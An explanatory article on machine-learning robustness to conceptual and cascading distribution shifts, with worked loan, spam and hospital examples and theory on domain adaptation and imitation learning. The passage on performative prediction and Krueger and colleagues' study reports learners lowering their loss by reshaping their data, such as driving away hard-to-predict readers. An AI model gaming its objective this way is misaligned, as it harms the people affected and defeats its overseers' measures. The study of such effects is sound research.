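# Robustness of machine-learning models to conceptual and cascading distribution shifts

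## What conceptual and cascading shifts are

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples. Each example pairs an input, X, with its correct answer, the label Y: a photograph and the animal in it, or a loan application and whether the borrower repaid. The rule works well as long as later cases resemble the examples. Statisticians call a change away from that resemblance distribution shift, and robustness is the degree to which a model stays accurate despite it. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes models that score very well on test data and then fail badly in use because the data suddenly changed.

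Most robustness tests change the inputs but not the correct answers, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred but still shows a dog. Conceptual and cascading shifts are harder. In a conceptual shift, the correct answer for an input changes, or the concept behind the answer does. In a cascading shift, one change or error causes others.

### Source and target distributions

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, set out the usual notation. Training data come from a source distribution and the data that the model meets in use come from a target distribution. Each is a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular label. A shift has occurred when the two differ. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

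P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y can be factored in two ways. The first is P(X)P(Y|X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is for that input. The second is P(Y)P(X|Y), where P(Y) is how common each label is and P(X|Y) describes the inputs with that label. Each standard type of shift is a change in one factor while the other factor in the same product stays fixed. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), label shift is a change in P(Y), and Y|X shift, the strict statistical form of conceptual shift, is a change in P(Y|X).

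Suppose a bank's model predicts that loan applicants with high incomes will repay and that all others will default. Half of the applicants have high incomes, and 90% of them repay, compared with 20% of the rest, so the model is right in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% of cases. If high earners fall to 20% of applicants while the repayment rate in each group stays the same, accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 82%. No rule based only on income group could do better, because the model still predicts the more likely outcome for each group.

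Suppose instead that the mix of applicants stays the same but only 40% of high earners repay. Accuracy drops to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%, and the best rule is now to predict default for everybody, which is right 70% of the time. Half of the applicants still have a high income, and the model still approves that half, so the change can't be detected from the applications or the model's predictions. It shows only in the repayments, once the loans fall due. The proofs about what no method can guarantee start from the fact that the best rule can change while the inputs stay the same.

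Suppose label shift lowers the overall repayment rate from 55% to 30%, while the share of high earners among repaid loans stays the same, as does their share among defaulted loans. By Bayes' rule, the repayment rate is then 76% among high earners and 8% among everyone else. The old prediction rule is still the best one, and its accuracy rises slightly.

| Case | High earners among applicants | High earners who repay | Others who repay | Model's accuracy | Best accuracy from income alone |
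|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 90% | 20% | 85% | 85% |
| Covariate shift | 20% | 90% | 20% | 82% | 82% |
| Label shift | 32% | 76% | 8% | 87% | 87% |
| Y\|X shift | 50% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 70% |

In both of the last two cases, 30% of the bank's applicants repay. The model needs no change in one case, but in the other it does worse than refusing every applicant. So the bank can learn very little from the overall repayment rate about whether its model still works.

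The categories also overlap. Raschka points out in *Machine Learning Q and AI* that a change in P(X) or P(Y|X) normally changes P(Y) too, unless two changes cancel. Conversely, in the label-shift row, P(Y|X) changes even though P(X|Y) stays fixed, so on a strict reading that row could also count as Y|X shift. It helps to read each name as indicating which factor stayed the same.

### Three uses of "conceptual shift"

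Many authors use "concept shift" to mean only a change in the conditional distribution P(Y|X). Notes on *distribution shift* from the University of Pennsylvania define it this way and give the example of a model that reads emotion in social media posts, where a new political climate can change how people express themselves. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example for language models. Asked which team Messi plays for, a model trained before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami, because the correct answer to the same question has changed since its training.

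Others use the term for the arrival of new categories, often called semantic shift. In the abstract of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) describe concept or semantic shift as the emergence of novel classes, and they give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a fox. But their formal definition is a change in P(Y|X) and doesn't mention new classes. The two problems need different remedies. A bank whose high earners stop repaying should relearn the link between income and repayment. A classifier that can only choose between "cat" and "dog" has no correct label for a fox, so it should decline to answer.

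In the third use, the label itself comes into question. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, call this model splintering. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping. A stopped heart was easy to check and coincided with everything else that mattered: the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be out of bed the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest the surgeons. Doctors changed the general definition to brain death, and Franklin and colleagues expect it to change again if anyone learns to rebuild brains. On their account, nearly every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features, and it splinters when those features stop occurring together.

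A conceptual shift differs from a Y|X shift because someone must decide how the concept applies under the new conditions. A loan default is a fact in the bank's books, so the bank can measure a new repayment rate by waiting. With X as "the heart has stopped" and Y as "the person is dead", P(Y|X) also fell, but a hospital cannot learn by waiting whether a person with a stopped heart and a working brain counts as dead. New training labels help only after someone decides this, so the continual retraining during deployment that Franklin and colleagues recommend is incomplete on its own. They call the whole task concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

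Some of the paper's examples fit the idea poorly. In one, a classifier has seen wolves only on snow and foxes only on grass, so it learns to tell white from green and mislabels a wolf on grass. The concept "wolf" is still clear here, and any person could supply the right label. The fault is a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in the source data but not in the target data. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, would probably accept this mixture of examples. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he places such cases on a continuum, with small changes of circumstance towards one end and changes of ontology, the basic list of what exists, at the other. A rough way to separate most cases is to ask whether an informed person could label the new input without first deciding what the word means.

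Conceptual shift is the umbrella term for all three uses.

### Where the taxonomies disagree

Terms other than "concept" also vary in meaning across the following three works. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) follows data-stream research in separating "real" drift, where P(Y|X) changes, from "virtual" drift, where only P(X) changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) is written for safety engineers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) reviews models that influence what they predict.

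| Work | Name for a changed P(Y given X) | Other usage that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Barboza and colleagues | Real concept drift, or "distributional shift" | "Concept drift" covers any change in P(X, Y) |
| Fybish and Susnjak | Concept shift | "Concept drift" covers any change in how the data arise |
| Yang and colleagues | Concept shift, conditional shift or concept drift | "Concept drift" has only this narrow sense |
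| Tamang and colleagues | Semantic shift | The same term covers new classes |
| Hodge and colleagues | Concept shift, provided that P(X) stays fixed | "Label shift" includes the arrival of a new class |
| Liu and colleagues | No main category | Sorts shifts by cause: selection bias, spurious correlation, label shift |

A recession might lower incomes and also make high earners less likely to repay, changing both P(X) and P(Y|X). Tamang and colleagues would call this a semantic shift, since their definition allows P(X) to change as well. Under Hodge and colleagues' stricter definitions, it is neither a covariate shift nor a concept shift, because both factors changed. Real shifts are often mixed in this way, so the stricter definitions leave many of them unnamed.

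Shifts can also be classified by timing. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift, using fraud as the running example. Drift is sudden when a policy changes overnight and recurring when there is a spike every Black Friday. The gradual and incremental types are hard to tell apart, because the examples of both involve fraudsters who slowly change their methods, such as by adapting over months. Timing is independent of the other classifications, since a covariate shift or a Y|X shift can happen at any speed.

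### One changed conditional, several causes

Whether a shift counts as a Y|X shift depends on the model's inputs. In the bank example, suppose that 98% of high earners in permanent jobs repay, but only 18% of those in temporary jobs do. If 90% of high earners have permanent jobs, the group's repayment rate is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 90%. If that share falls to 27.5%, the repayment rate falls to 40%, the same drop as in the earlier example. This is a Y|X shift for a model given only income, but a covariate shift for a model given both income and contract type, because the repayment rate for each contract type has not changed.

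Barboza and colleagues base their taxonomy on this sort of difference. They describe the data with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes plus some noise, and they classify a drift by the equation or noise term that changed. Exogenous drift changes a variable that has no causes within the model. Endogenous drift changes how one variable responds to its causes, and it is called target drift when that variable is the label. Structural drift adds or removes a cause, as when a new tax begins to affect demand for a product. Confounder drift changes a common cause of an input and the label. In their medical example, disease severity is the common cause, because sicker patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too,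 even though the treatment works as well as before at each level of severity.

Confounder drift and target drift can look the same in data that don't record severity. Barboza and colleagues concede that observational data alone cannot separate them when the confounder is hidden. They also show that if the label causes none of the observed features, target drift does not change P(X), as in the bank example. If the label causes some of them, the drift can also change the inputs, where monitoring might detect it.

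In a causal graph, a variable's distribution is the sum, over all values of its causes, of its conditional distribution given those values times their probability. Changing either factor at one point in the graph can also change the distributions of variables further down, so a small cascade can occur within a single dataset.

### Three routes of cascading shift

"Cascading shift" is not a standard term. Researchers have studied its parts under other names and have used "cascade" to mean several other things. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* uses it for problems that often begin when a team defines and collects its data. In complex-systems research, *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) models linked systems that each have a tipping point, so that a sudden change in one can trigger a sudden change in the next. In that model, a sequence of changes can skip an intermediate system,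 so monitoring only that system could miss the cascade.

A cascading shift is any shift that causes further shifts. The term describes what caused a change, whereas "covariate" and "Y|X" describe which part of the distribution changed, so a cascade can consist of either type. It helps to distinguish three routes by which one shift can lead to another.

A model can disturb its own inputs. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece joins the input for the next, so after an early mistake the model is working from text that its training data may not have contained. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks for AI agents, defines the simplest case, a "cascade error", as a wrong answer that was reasonable given an earlier wrong result and that would become right or nearly right if that result were corrected.

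This kind of inheritance leaves the model's skill at each step intact. Self-conditioning, a language model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, is more worrying because it could spoil even a step that doesn't use the faulty result. For agents that learn by trial and error, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the spread of a one-step change into whole sequences of states, actions and rewards as a consequence of the original shift rather than another source of shift. This is sensible, since otherwise one fault early in a long run would look like dozens.

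A shift can also pass from one model to another. Suppose the bank's loan model gets its income flag from a second model, which infers income from account records. An update then makes the second model wrongly flag a fifth of the lower earners as high earners. Applicants flagged as high earners now make up 60% of all applicants, and 78% of them repay, down from 90%. The loan model's accuracy falls from 85% to 79%. This is a Y|X shift for the loan model, even though borrowers' behavior hasn't changed.

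*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives a rule for each step in tracing a shift back to its origin. If a variable shifts along with its causes, and its response to them is stable, the search moves to those causes. If it shifts while its known causes do not, either its own mechanism has changed or a hidden factor is affecting it. In the bank example, the account records would look normal but the flags would not, which points to the updated model.

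On the third route the world reacts. Fybish and Susnjak give a lending example: a model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost causes the default. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the distribution it is trying to predict. To handle it formally, researchers replace the fixed target distribution with a distribution map D(θ), which returns the data that arise once a model with parameters θ is in use. The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk,

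PR(θ) = the expected loss ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear in both the loss and the data, so a model can lower its risk either by predicting the world better or by making the world easier to predict. In the lending case, if the higher rate cuts repayment among lower earners from 20% to 10%, the model's accuracy rises from 85% to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 90%, even though the model has made half of the applicants worse off.

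Reactions to a prediction can also make it wrong. For example, a hospital model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff follow up, and the patient stays well, so a useful prediction is recorded as wrong. Fybish and Susnjak class this as a model-caused concept shift, because the link between the patient's features and the outcome has changed. A triage system that changes which patients come in causes a covariate shift instead.

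Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning algorithm will lower its loss by changing the data it sees. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by learning what its readers like, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. In their simplest test, a learner had to predict two numbers, and a bad guess on one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this effect. When training also included an outer loop that copied the most successful of several learners, they often did, although the performance measure was the same. The tests are tiny and date from 2020, but they distinguish a shift that a model causes by accident from one that its training has selected for, both of which can be called "feedback".

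### The 2021 research agenda

Researchers have wanted to test models against such changes since at least 2021, when Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In discussing rare and extreme events, they called for two kinds of test environment that ordinary benchmarks lacked. In one, random shocks of different kinds would irreversibly alter how the environment develops. In the other, a system's outputs would affect its surroundings and create feedback loops. Their motivating example was the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another's effects on the market.

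A benchmark made of separate test items can provide neither. An image classifier is shown the same next photograph whether or not it got the last one right, so the effects of a shock end with the item that contains it. This is the reason for the call for interactive environments, where earlier events affect what an agent faces later.

An aside about stop signs in the same pages illustrates conceptual shift. A driver should ignore a stop sign on a shirt, on an open gate, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. These signs may look much like an ordinary stop sign, but the right response is different.

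## Theory: what can and cannot be guaranteed

A model's error on a large test sample is normally close to its error on new cases, and statisticians can prove how close if the sample and the new cases come from the same distribution. The proof relies mainly on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the inequality no longer applies when a model moves from a source distribution to a target. Any guarantee about the target therefore needs an extra assumption about how the two distributions are related. This assumption concerns labels that nobody has collected yet in a Y|X shift, and a distribution that depends on the model in a cascading shift.

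### What unlabelled data cannot show

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on the mail of its existing users and then gives it to a new one. Newsletters make up 30% of everybody's mail, and the existing users want them. The new user might want them too, or she might consider them spam. In both cases she receives the same mail and has the same opinions about everything in it except the newsletters. The filter couldn't distinguish the two cases even with ten years of her incoming messages, because her opinion of newsletters doesn't appear in them.

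Any decision a filter makes about a newsletter is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one is 15% or more. Tossing a coin for each newsletter gives 15% in both, and no method has a better worst case. A drift alarm that monitors only the messages must go off equally often in both worlds, so an alarm that always detects the change also always goes off when nothing has changed.

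*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) gives a general proof for image classifiers that if two ways of labelling are compatible with the same distribution of images, no method that uses only the images can determine which one applies. The paper adds that side information can still reveal the change. In the newsletter example, the new user might delete every newsletter unread. A single labelled newsletter would also be enough, since each way of labelling gives all newsletters the same label.

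The same obstacle applies to estimating a model's accuracy without target labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that this is possible for an arbitrary classifier if and only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave only one possible P(Y|X) in the target. So no single estimator works for every type of shift. In the loan example, if high earners fall from 50% to 32% of applicants, the model's accuracy is 83% under covariate shift but 87% under label shift, even though the applications look the same in both cases.

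Assuming covariate shift rules out a change in P(Y|X), but it does not guarantee that adaptation will succeed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions: that the source and target inputs are similar, that some classifier available to the learner has low error on both distributions, and that the shift is a covariate shift. They proved that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two cannot guarantee success for any method that lacks target labels.

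The covariate-shift assumption is weak because it connects source and target labels only at identical inputs. If the existing users' mail is all in English and the new user's is all in Portuguese, the assumption doesn't help the filter label the new user's mail. Zhao (2026) proves this limit in *From Approximation to Emergence* with another pair of worlds. Their target rules agree on every input in the source and give opposite labels on the inputs it lacks. Both worlds produce the same training data, so any learner with only source data must fail on the new inputs in at least one of them.

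Ben-David, Lu and colleagues also cast doubt on a standard remedy for covariate shift, which gives each source example more weight if its input is more common in the target. They constructed pairs of tasks that cannot be told apart by their inputs, where this reweighting greatly helps in one task and severely hurts in the other.

### The domain-adaptation bound

The best-known positive result comes from the same year and the same first author. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a binary classifier h that a learning method has picked from some set H of candidates. Write ε_S(h) for its error on the source and ε_T(h) for its error on the target. Then

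ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term is the ordinary source error, which training tries to reduce.

The second term, the divergence d, measures how much source and target inputs differ in ways that the classifiers in H can detect. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between these fractions over all pairs. Computing d requires no labels. In practice, one can approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does badly, d is small.

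The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in H can reach.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than the rate at which they disagree on the source.
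3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + ½ d, plus the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

In the spam example the inputs have not changed, so d = 0. Suppose the filter is also perfect on the existing users' mail, so ε_S = 0. If the new user wants newsletters, λ = 0 and the bound on her error is zero. If she doesn't, any filter misclassifies each newsletter either for her or for the existing users, so λ = 0.3, and the filter's actual error on her mail is also 30%. Both d and ε_S can be measured without her labels, but they are zero in both cases. Only λ reflects the conceptual shift, and computing it requires target labels.

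Ben-David and colleagues said they expected the source and target labelling rules to differ little in practice, so they concentrated on the inputs. Their spam-filter example assumes that users broadly agree about what is spam. That kind of assumption was fair for much of the language processing they had in mind, since a noun in a newspaper is usually still a noun in an email. But a conceptual shift breaks it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) states that there is no hope of successful adaptation when λ is large.

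Trying to reduce d can even increase λ. Many later methods train a neural network to give source and target inputs similar representations. Suppose the source is book reviews, the target is electronics reviews, and half of each are positive. A network that maps positive electronics reviews onto negative book reviews, and vice versa, matches the two distributions just as well as one that pairs them correctly. The source error and the divergence would both be zero, but every target prediction would be wrong. Zhao warns of this kind of failure in domain-adversarial training, which trains the network so that a second classifier cannot tell the domains apart. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* goes further and derives a lower bound on the joint error for any method based on such representations.

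The bound is also numerically loose. Estimating d from m unlabelled inputs per domain adds a term,

4 √[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With V = 10, 10,000 inputs from each domain and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 0.57, when no error rate can exceed 1. Modern networks have far larger VC dimensions. I​t would be a mistake to read the bound as a forecast of target error, but it does show where a failure can come from.

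Ben-David and colleagues also studied learners that have a few target labels and minimise a weighted mixture of the two errors, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. The mixed error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ). In the second spam world, equal weights cut the possible gap from 30 to 15 percentage points, and α = 1 removes it. But a small target sample gives a noisy estimate, so the best weight depends on the number of labels from each domain as well as on the divergence.

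### Noisy labels and inputs that never overlap

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, object that earlier theory assumes deterministic labels, meaning each input has exactly one correct label. This is rarely true of real data. Two borrowers with identical applications can have different outcomes because of luck or something not covered in the application.

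This objection isn't quite fair to the 2010 bound. Ben-David and colleagues explicitly let their labelling function take fractional values, so 0.9 means a 90% chance of a positive label. This works for a classifier that outputs only 0 (no) or 1 (yes). If it outputs 1, its expected error is 0.1, which is the distance between 1 and 0.9. The objection has more force when a model outputs a probability. If a model outputs 0.5 for a fair coin, its distance from the labelling function is zero, but its average absolute distance from the actual outcome, which is always 0 or 1, is 0.5. The 2019 version of the theory that Chen and Xia criticise in detail does allow such outputs. They are also right that the older results don't cover regression or other losses.

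Label noise can also make the 2010 bound loose, even where it is valid. Suppose 10% of labels in each domain are random errors and nothing has shifted. The best classifier then has 10% error on each domain, so λ = 0.2 and the bound allows a target error of 30% when the true figure is 10%. A conceptual shift enlarges λ, but a large λ can also come from noisy labels or from a set H with no good classifier, so it does not prove that a conceptual shift has occurred.

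Chen and Xia's second objection seems stronger to methodologists who want to measure a Y|X shift, because it concerns the definition itself. The older definition compares the source and target labelling rules at the same input and then averages over inputs. If some target inputs never occur in the source, the source rule has no particular value there. For example, nobody can say how often the English-speaking users would have marked a Portuguese newsletter as spam. The average can then take almost any value, however much data is collected.

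Their replacement compares neighbouring inputs. It uses entropic optimal transport, which pairs source inputs with target inputs so as to keep the average distance between partners low, with a penalty, weighted by a number β, that spreads out the pairing. The Y|X shift is then

the average, over pairs (x_S, x_T), of the distance between the source labels at x_S and the target labels at x_T

For yes-or-no labels, the distance is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". The resulting upper bound on target error is the source error plus a multiple of the input shift plus a multiple of this Y|X shift. The multiples depend on how fast the model's output can change with its input and how fast the loss can change with the output and the label.

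The new quantity is well defined when the inputs don't overlap, and it can be estimated from samples. But estimating it takes labels from both domains, so it measures a conceptual shift only after the fact, and the two-worlds argument still applies. It also counts some covariate shift as Y|X shift. Suppose every flat sells for exactly €2,000 per square metre, all the source flats measure 50 square metres and all the target flats 100. The measure gives a Y|X shift of €100,000 even though the pricing rule is the same in both places, because it compares the price of a small flat with the price of a large one. Finally, no single setting of β is proved to give both a unique pairing and agreement with the older definition when the inputs are identical, because the first proof needs β > 0 and the second needs β = 0.

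### Recording the hidden variable

Some Y|X shifts disappear when the model gets another input, as with contract type in the loan example. Let C be a variable that affects the label but that nobody recorded. By the law of total probability,

P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X, C = c) × P(C = c|X)

If the first factor is stable and the second changes, a model that uses only X can face a Y|X shift, while a model that uses both X and C faces only a covariate shift.

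*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) discusses a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. The order itself is informative because doctors tend to test people who seem ill. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients. Of the 2,000 with symptoms, half have the disease, and of the 8,000 without symptoms, 2% do. At first the hospital tests everyone with symptoms and 400 people without. Later it starts screening and tests 4,000 people without symptoms.

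| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Tested patients with the disease | 1,008 | 1,080 |
| Disease rate among tested patients | 42% | 18% |
| Rate among tested patients with symptoms | 50% | 50% |
| Rate among tested patients without symptoms | 2% | 2% |

After the change, a model whose only input is the test order will badly overestimate the risk, while one that also uses the symptoms needs no correction.

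This account becomes trivial if C is the date. Any change over time then counts as a covariate shift, because the relationship between inputs and labels on each date is fixed. But last year's data contains no examples from next year's dates for the model to learn from. Recording C is useful only if the values it takes in the target also occurred in the source, together with the relevant values of X. If the hospital had tested nobody without symptoms under the old policy, its records couldn't have shown what a test order means for such a patient.

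P(Y|X, C) must also be stable, and showing that C explains the shift is not enough to establish this. Recording more information would not settle the heart-transplant case in the previous section, where someone has to decide what "dead" means.

Thams and colleagues take a different approach for cases where it is known which mechanism will change but not how. In their version of the example, the testing rate depends on the patient's age and on whether the patient has the disease. They hold the rest of the distribution fixed, vary the testing rates for sick and healthy patients, and search for the combination at which the model performs worst. This requires only source data and a person who can say which changes are plausible. Without limits on the change, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is of little use to a developer. A model that ignored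 the test and predicted from age alone would be unaffected by the change, but it would lose a useful predictor.

### When more source data does harm

The results so far only give an upper limit on the target error. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) calculate it exactly for a simple case, ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to the data while penalising large coefficients. In the source, the label is β·x plus noise, where β contains one coefficient for each feature. In the target, the coefficients change to β′ but the inputs keep the same distribution, so this is a pure Y|X shift. They set the penalty to the value that is best for the source, as a careful practitioner without target labels would.

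The main result is already visible with one feature. Suppose its variance is 1 and its coefficient is 1 in the source. With no data at all, the penalty keeps the learned coefficient at 0. With unlimited data, the learned coefficient is 1. The expected squared error on the target, leaving out noise, is the squared difference between the learned and true coefficients:

| True coefficient in the target | Error with no data | Error with unlimited source data |
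|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Once the true coefficient falls below 0.5, it is closer to zero than to the source value, so a model that has learned the source relationship perfectly predicts worse than one with a coefficient of zero.

With many features, two numbers describe the shift. The scaling factor κ is the length of β′ divided by the length of β, and θ is the angle between them. The error with no data is proportional to κ², and the error with unlimited data to 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ². More data therefore helps when κ cos θ is above ½ and hurts when it is below ½. If the coefficient vector changes direction but keeps its length, more data hurts when θ exceeds 60 degrees. If some features lose their effect and the rest keep theirs, more data hurts when the remaining features account for less than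 half of the original signal.

For features of equal variance, Nguyen and colleagues show that the error moves steadily from one end to the other as data accumulate, so comparing the two ends is enough. They call the threshold a phase transition, by analogy with physics, because the lowest achievable error has a kink there when the numbers of examples and features both grow without limit. The amount of label noise does not affect the threshold.

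The pattern is more complicated when features differ in variance, because a model needs more data to learn the low-variance ones. If only the low-variance features change their meaning, target error can fall at first, while the model is learning the stable features, and then rise. If only the high-variance features change, the error can rise first and fall later, so a developer who stopped collecting data when the error first rose would miss the later improvement.

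Nguyen and colleagues tested how far this carries over to other models. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They then gave it examples that followed one rule and scored its final answer by another. The errors closely matched the theory, and under a strong shift, longer lists of examples made the answers worse. They also trained simple classifiers on 10,000 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits and of clothing. In the test set, they shuffled some components between images so that those components no longer predicted the label. When few components were left intact, more training data reduced accuracy.

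The image tests are weaker evidence for a pure Y|X shift than the transformer tests, since shuffling components independently of the rest of the picture also produces unusual images. All of the tests build in a shift that contradicts much of what a model learns from the source. The harm comes from fitting the source well while knowing nothing about the target, so the result doesn't mean that developers should collect less data. Someone who knew that a coefficient had shrunk to 0.4 could shrink the prediction to match, but Nguyen and colleagues offer no method for detecting such a change.

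### Errors that compound over a run

In a cascading shift, the model's own behaviour can create the target distribution. The clearest theory of this comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the learner trains on recordings of the expert's situations (called states) and actions. For a driving model, these recordings mostly show a good driver steering from the middle of the lane. One bad turn may take the model to the edge of the road, which the recordings rarely cover. This is a covariate shift, because the model's error changes which states it encounters but not the right action in each state.

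*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much loss this can cause. Suppose a run has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let e be the average rate at which the learner picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the learner follows the expert's path and incurs no more loss than the expert does. After that, in the worst case, it never recovers and incurs a loss of 1 at every step.

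The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the error rates over all steps, which is eT. A mistake can cost at most T. Multiplying the two gives

extra cost ≤ eT²

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, the maximum possible for a run, so it is useless for a learner that is right 99% of the time. But a learner can reach this bound. If it always gets the first step wrong and would get all the others right, its average error rate is exactly 1%, and it can still lose all 100 steps.

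Spreading the errors evenly helps somewhat. The chance of having made a mistake by step t is then at most et, and summing this over the run bounds the expected loss at eT(T + 1)/2, or 50.5. If the errors are also independent, the expected loss can be calculated exactly, and the learner spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps off the path. The loss still grows roughly quadratically with T while eT is small, because doubling the length of the run doubles both the number of chances to fail and the average number of steps lost after a failure.

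The number of steps lost depends on how quickly the learner recovers from a mistake. If it always recovered within three steps and made an average of one mistake per run, it would lose about three steps per run instead of 37. Behaviour cloning does not guarantee such recovery, because e does not measure the learner's behaviour in states that the expert never visits.

DAgger (dataset aggregation) collects the missing data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The learner performs the task, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In effect, the training distribution moves towards the target distribution that the learner creates.

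Now let e be the error rate on the learner's own states. Over T steps it makes eT mistakes on average. If each mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, then

extra cost ≤ ueT

plus a term that shrinks as the training rounds accumulate. With e = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 3, the bound is 3.

| Assumption, with e = 0.01 and T = 100 | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Error rate on expert's states, errors at any step, no recovery | up to 100 |
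| The same, with errors spread evenly | up to 50.5 |
| The same, with errors also independent | about 37 |
| Error rate on learner's own states, each mistake costing at most 3 | up to 3 |

The comparison makes DAgger look better than it is, for two reasons. An error rate of 1% is harder to achieve on the learner's own states than on the expert's, because the learner's states are more varied. And if even the expert cannot undo a mistake, as when the car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training and can say what to do in situations that a good driver would never get into.

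Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth in error can sometimes be avoided. They measured how often the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, rather than counting errors at each step. In a simple version, the learner chooses from a finite list of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that includes the expert's own deterministic policy. A policy that departs from the expert in more than 1% of runs is very unlikely to match 2,000 recorded expert runs perfectly. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any such policy matches them all is below 5%. Otherwise, a learner that picks a policy matching every recorded run loses on average at most 1% of T, or one step in 100, without consulting the expert again.

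This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, because a per-step error rate of 1% is a weak assumption that allows a mistake in every run. Foster and colleagues made the stronger assumption that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the difficulty of learning this policy doesn't grow with the length of the run. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert is then linear in T, and they proved that methods like DAgger cannot do better in general without further assumptions. Their assumption fails if the expert relies on information that the learner lacks.

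In physical control, error can grow much faster than quadratically with T. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so a learner almost never matches the expert exactly, and counting mismatches would give e = 1. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) instead measured the distance between actions. They proved that the learner's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in T, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system is stable, so that disturbances die out. This can happen because the recordings may never show how the expert would correct a particular deviation, and a learner that guesses wrongly can amplify it. A deviation that grows by 5% a step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

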